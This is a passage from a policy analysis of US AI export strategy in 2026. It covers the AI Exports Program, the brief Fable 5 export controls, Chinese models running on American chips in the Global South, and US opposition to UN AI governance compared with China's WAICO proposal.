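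The call partly addresses the critics' concerns by saying that a proposal will usually have a stronger case where demand is proven and where American help could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology. The Southeast Asian plans also fit the critics' advice better than South Korea did. But Malaysia was already attracting heavy data center investment without this program, so American companies might well have built a cloud there anyway. Brunei may be a better test of whether the program makes a difference, because it is a much smaller market.

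CNAS wants the government to concentrate its money and staff on "swing markets", which it defines as countries where private companies may invest less than the country's strategic importance and economic potential would justify. IFP suggests Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia. But the November 2026 chip rule covers Brazil and Indonesia, so BIS has made American AI harder to buy in two of the three countries where IFP would promote it most.

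Winter-Levy and Tawil want the Commerce Department to publish a list of priority countries so that companies know where to go. CNAS would have the United States publicly welcome every country while quietly spending more on some. The quieter approach is probably better diplomacy, given how much governments resented their placement in the Diffusion Rule's tiers, but companies would have to learn the priorities some other way.

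A better list would not change the fact that deals that need government help are often the ones without a good business case, as Winter-Levy and Tawil admit. IFP mentions a one-gigawatt data center that Microsoft and G42 planned in Kenya, which has reportedly stalled, and advises companies to match the size of a project to real demand. The countries where China is a serious competitor are also the ones that most want to keep buying from both the United States and China.

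### Packages that keep data at home

Many governments want American technology without depending on the United States for it, and American officials have adopted some of their language about sovereignty. When the call for proposals opened, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke of sharing a "trusted, sovereign AI stack" with the world, according to the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026).

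IFP proposes two ways for American companies to protect foreign customers' data. A company can build the data center inside the customer's country, so that the data stays under local law. It can also use confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even during processing. CNAS also proposes common technical standards, which would let a customer replace one supplier without rebuilding the rest of the system.

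These measures deal well with the fear that foreigners will read a country's data, but do much less about the fear that a foreign government will switch the service off. IFP recommends clouds run by American companies partly because the operator can revoke access. That is a sensible precaution against smuggling and misuse, but it is also what a cautious buyer worries about. Winter-Levy and Tawil describe a political row in France over the government's hosting of health data on Microsoft's cloud. Storing the data locally would not have helped, because the dispute was over whether the US government could access it. France eventually moved to a domestic supplier.

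### The Fable 5 cutoff

In June 2026, the US government showed that it was willing to cut off foreign users by imposing export controls on Fable 5, then the newest model from the American developer Anthropic, after disagreeing with the company about whether the model was safe to deploy. Anthropic withdrew access to the model completely. At the time, the application window for the AI Exports Program had less than three weeks left.

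Phoenix Tech's *The Paradox of America's AI Strategy* (2026), a Chinese-language account of Axios reporting, includes reactions to the ban on foreign use. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that such a sudden and arbitrary ban showed that policymakers no longer valued the thinking behind the export program. An unnamed person in the industry predicted that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American products if Washington could turn them off at any time.

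White House spokesman Kush Desai defended the controls as part of balancing innovation with national security. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind Pax Silica, later said the "brief curbs" on Fable and a related model, Mythos, were meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep …* (2026).

The controls were still in force on 17 June. By 26 July Helberg was calling them brief, and in August GPPi wrote that the government had lifted them, so they probably lasted between several days and six weeks.

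Helberg's defense is reasonable on security grounds. A government that believes a model could help attackers damage infrastructure has good reason to delay its release, and a short delay affects foreign customers little. But the harm Ball and others described does not depend much on how long the controls lasted. A bank or ministry that builds a service on an American model needs to know that the service will still work next month. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist who thought the export program was still worth joining, advised companies to plan for suddenly losing one part of their package.

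The first premise of the push claim is that a US policy can make the American offer less reliable. This episode supports that premise more directly than the Diffusion Rule does, because this restriction took effect. It also made clear why a buyer might prefer an open-weight model, which no government can withdraw. Still, the critics were only predicting lost sales, which is weaker evidence than canceled contracts would be. The 78 applications suggest that American companies, at least, were not deterred.

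### Chinese models on American chips

It is hard to measure how widely people in the Global South use Chinese models. A company can download an open-weight model once and serve it to thousands of people without telling its developer. Counts of visits to a chatbot's website miss those users, while download counts include people who try a model once and delete it. Any estimate for a country depends heavily on which measure it uses.

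CNAS found that by December 2025, Chinese open-weight models were outperforming American open-weight models in many languages, including less widely spoken ones. That comparison leaves out closed American models, which are often stronger. Alibaba and Huawei were also marketing "AI in a box", which bundles chips, cloud services and models for customers with little technical expertise.

At least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon, also sell access to DeepSeek's latest model, according to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026). Several are American companies running Chinese models on American chips. The model is therefore easy to get, but the count does not measure how many Kenyans or Indonesians use it.

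Their finding complicates the strategy of selling the whole stack, because the data centers full of American chips being built in Latin America, the Middle East and Southeast Asia can also run Chinese models. Feldgoise and colleagues argue that American success in hardware is undermining the American position in models. Chinese developers can also earn money when these data centers run their models. Moonshot AI, for example, requires companies that make more than $20 million a year from serving its Kimi K3 model to negotiate terms with it.

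The November 2026 chip rule does not close this route, because it restricts computing power for Chinese companies, and the customer here is usually an American or local company that has chosen a Chinese model. The AI Exports Program does not close it either. The program keeps Chinese models out of its own packages but cannot stop a customer from downloading one afterwards. IFP thinks selling cloud services would help, because a customer who buys only hardware has to find the software elsewhere. But Amazon's cloud offers DeepSeek, so a customer of an American cloud can still choose a Chinese model.

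The United States could forbid buyers from running Chinese models on exported American chips. The ban would be hard to enforce, and it would give buyers who care about their independence a new reason to look for other hardware. The United States could instead allow this use and compete by offering cheaper or open American models that work well in local languages.

How much it matters which models run on American chips depends on what the United States wants from its exports. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"*, argues for selling American computing power to the world, "just not to China". A Malaysian data center's choice of model makes little difference to American chip sales or to Washington's ability to restrict supply later. But selling chips is not enough if the aim is to have the world's schools and ministries use American models.

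## US opposition to global governance of AI

The Trump administration offers other countries American technology as an alternative to global rules. On 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI, Axios (2025) reported. He also said the United States would help partners build their own AI systems on American technology, and cited the AI Exports Program, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

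### What the UN set up

"Global governance of AI" can mean binding rules from a central body, a shared scientific assessment, or a forum where governments discuss their policies. The UN has created an assessment body and a forum, but no regulator.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly used one resolution to establish the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments, companies and researchers compare approaches. The Panel's 40 experts review existing research and publish an annual report. Their first report, in July 2026, put the US share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because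 they thought this would politicize the evidence. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said regulation would stay in "sovereign jurisdictions", according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

In February 2026, the US representative told the General Assembly that the Panel and the Dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the statement. Officially, then, the United States has rejected the scientific assessment and the forum as well as binding rules.

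In practice the Trump administration has been less strict. The United States could have forced a vote on the August 2025 resolution but let it pass by consensus, and an American official spoke at the Dialogue's first session. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg of the State Department said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. The administration had not yet decided how to do so, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

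Kratsios had some reason to worry about binding rules. In the same Security Council debate, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "coherent global regulatory frameworks", and Panama's foreign minister wanted an international framework for developing and deploying AI. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted global rules to limit the power of "a few countries and private companies", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. American officials could reasonably suspect that some supporters of the Dialogue hope it will become more powerful. But its current mandate covers only one more session, so it is far from being a regulator.

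### From Biden's resolution to Trump's rejection

In March 2024, under Biden, the United States led the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which called for safe, secure and trustworthy systems. Sierra Leone's foreign minister later said that 120 countries co-sponsored it and all 193 members joined the consensus. In December 2024, when the United States presided over the Security Council, Secretary of State Antony Blinken was due to chair a meeting on AI that the United Nations called a signature event of the presidency.

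Trump's first administration had also worked through international bodies. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the administration endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. But in Trump's second term, the United States declined to sign a non-binding declaration at the Paris AI summit in early 2025, and Kratsios went further in September and rejected global governance of AI outright.

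Biden's diplomacy at the UN did not get developing countries better access to chips. Ten months after the American resolution, his administration put most of the UN's members in tier 2 of the Diffusion Rule. Trump's officials dropped the rule's caps on chips but opposed a UN role in AI. Kratsios drew on this contrast in New Delhi in February 2026, reminding his Indian audience that the Diffusion Rule had placed their country in a "supposed second tier".

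In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration complained that too many efforts by international bodies promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct that did not fit American values, according to a passage that Nextgov quotes. It added that Chinese companies had influenced some of these efforts to shape the standards for surveillance and facial recognition. The plan still favored working within these bodies. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* quotes its recommendation that the United States use its position in them to "vigorously advocate" for rules that promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence. CSIS read Kratsios's Security Council speech as a different strategy of minimizing the role of international bodies.

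### "Real AI sovereignty"

In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, delivered in New Delhi, Kratsios (2026) repeated that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". He argued that AI governance has to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that policies focused on speculative risks protect established companies and cut developing countries off from the AI economy. He said governments should therefore adopt the best technology available now while their own companies learn to build alternatives. He defined "real AI sovereignty" as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people", and said that no country could realistically build the whole AI stack alone.

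Kratsios also offered help. Several American agencies and a new World Bank fund were starting programs to finance AI in developing countries. A "Tech Prosperity Corps" within the US Peace Corps would send technical volunteers to help governments use AI in public services.

This was a serious answer to many poorer countries' requests at the UN for money, equipment and skills, but it did not offer them a say in common rules or a guarantee that American companies would keep supplying them. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, told the same summit that every organization running AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button" (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Participants in a July discussion told Tanner and colleagues that many Pax Silica members had sought reassurance, after the Fable 5 cutoff that June, that they would keep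 their access to the best American models.

### China's proposals

China has used the UN to present itself as a partner of developing countries. In 2024, it led a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building, meaning help with skills, infrastructure and institutions. The Assembly adopted the nonbinding resolution by consensus. Pakistan's defense minister called it the first multilaterally agreed "blueprint" on the subject.

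China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after the American plan. CSIS describes the Chinese plan as making the UN the main venue for AI governance and linking rules to narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries. The plan is Chinese policy and does not bind other governments. In September 2025, Ma Zhaoxu, a senior Chinese diplomat, told the Security Council that China would also provide developing countries with 200 training and support programs on AI and the digital economy.

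The most ambitious Chinese proposal was the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang announced at a Shanghai conference in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) adds that Indonesia and Pakistan signed, the headquarters will be in Shanghai, and Guterres attended the ceremony. Fudan University (2026) lists seven more signatories on 31 July, including Vietnam, Tanzania and Brunei.

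By November 2026, WAICO had 38 founding members, but China had just become the first to ratify the agreement and the organization was not yet fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize saw WAICO as more about optics than clear commitments. Fifty-three African governments had joined China's declaration in September 2024, but only ten signed the WAICO agreement on the first day.

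Chinese diplomats remained active at the UN in 2026. In February, they urged the Scientific Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue". *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that a Chinese vice minister promoted the country's role in UN-led rules in May. At the Geneva dialogue in July, China's ambassador spoke about bridging divides in AI.

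### How Global South governments responded

In February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote on the appointment of the Panel's members. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting no and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that the matter had come to a vote.

The vote on the UN's scientific panel on AI shows how isolated the United States was, but it is poor evidence of support for China. American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes alongside China, Russia and many developing countries, according to Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of a Russian nominee's ties to state institutions. Another 72 members did not vote, which could have many explanations.

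A government's position on one UN proposal on AI is a weak guide to its position on another, and an even weaker one to its view of China. Russia voted for the Panel's members, but in the September 2025 debate its representative questioned whether AI in general fell within the Security Council's mandate, according to the United Nations transcript. The United States joined the consensus that created the Panel, then voted against its members six months later.

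The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries as endorsers, including China, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, as well as the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. The declaration supports wider access to AI and closer cooperation, but it is non-binding and refers to "industry-led voluntary measures" on security. The Trump administration can evidently accept an international text on AI if it is voluntary enough and creates no new UN body.

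The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Her themes were probably closer to most governments' priorities than one would expect given American hostility to the UN. In consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

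The Geneva session produced no binding rules. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the main proposal, a "Dialogue of Dialogues", as a way to connect existing initiatives without creating a supranational regulator. Costa Rica suggested that countries agree by 2027 on basics such as shared terms and comparable risk categories, which could save a small country's developers from certifying the same product several times. Chatham House thinks the UN can achieve most through this kind of technical work, since it cannot constrain the United States or China. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

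### Does American opposition help China?

CSIS argued in 2025 that Washington's rejection of global AI governance added to a "leadership vacuum" that China appeared ready to fill. Wong and Fedasiuk, more concerned about markets, argue that if Chinese ideas shape international standards, Chinese companies will sell their models abroad more easily and American companies will face higher costs. They want the United States to take part in UN talks because China can gain goodwill by participating, even if its participation has been partly for show.

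Earlier American participation did not stop China from advancing its own proposals. In 2024, when the Biden administration was fully engaged at the UN, China won consensus for its own resolution a few months after the American one. China also proposed WAICO two months before Kratsios's Security Council speech. Washington's later opposition may have helped China recruit members, but no one has shown that any government joined for that reason. The November 2026 chip rule cannot explain why Brazil and Indonesia joined, since they signed four months before the rule named them.

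Defenders of the American position say UN processes are slow and open to Chinese influence. The UN has certainly been slow. An advisory body recommended a scientific panel in September 2024, and the panel's first report came out almost two years later. CSIS itself doubts that the UN is the best place for substantial action. But Chinese influence over the Dialogue is not very dangerous if the Dialogue is too weak to achieve much, and if it might become important, staying out would leave American officials with less chance to resist that influence. The administration's own Action Plan recommended arguing for American positions inside these bodies, which seems the better approach.

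Another reply is that countries choose technology for its price and quality, not because of speeches at the UN. Participants in the July discussion said that several companies were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable, and that some were using both. They also thought China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. Kratsios said in New Delhi that more than three-quarters of the billion people using the leading American AI platforms were outside the United States. His figure includes users in rich countries, so it is weak evidence of use in the Global South, but many foreigners clearly use American products despite American opposition to UN governance.

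Premise 4 of the push claim is that using Chinese technology brings a country closer to China on rules and politics. Testing it properly would require comparing the votes of countries that use a lot of Chinese AI with those of otherwise similar countries that do not. The Panel vote is no help, because almost everyone who took part voted the same way. Several governments have combined support for UN rules or membership in China's organization with ties to American AI:

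| Country | Position on global governance | Tie to the United States on AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kazakhstan | Signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026 | Joined Pax Silica in June 2026 |
| Brunei | Signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026 | Due to get an American data center |
| Costa Rica | Led talks, with Spain, on creating the Panel and Dialogue | Joined Pax Silica in June 2026 |
| El Salvador | Co-chaired the Geneva dialogue | Joined Pax Silica in June 2026 |
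| Panama | Called for an international regulatory framework in 2025 | Joined Pax Silica in June 2026 |

These five cases show that a government can want a UN forum, or even join WAICO, without giving up on American technology. The cases were hand-picked, so they cannot show what is typical.

A government can also support a UN forum without adopting China's domestic AI rules. Wong and Fedasiuk describe Chinese rules that restrict training data and model outputs and require developers to complete reviews before offering a service. One benchmark from a Chinese government think tank tests how models handle "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty. Voting for the Scientific Panel does not commit a government to any of this. A national law that required developers to register their models and pass a political review would be better evidence of Chinese influence, particularly if officials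 had drafted it with Chinese help.

Kratsios's principle that AI governance should be local would give American diplomats little basis for objecting to such a law. They could object more easily in a forum like the Dialogue, where protecting human rights was a recurring theme in Geneva.
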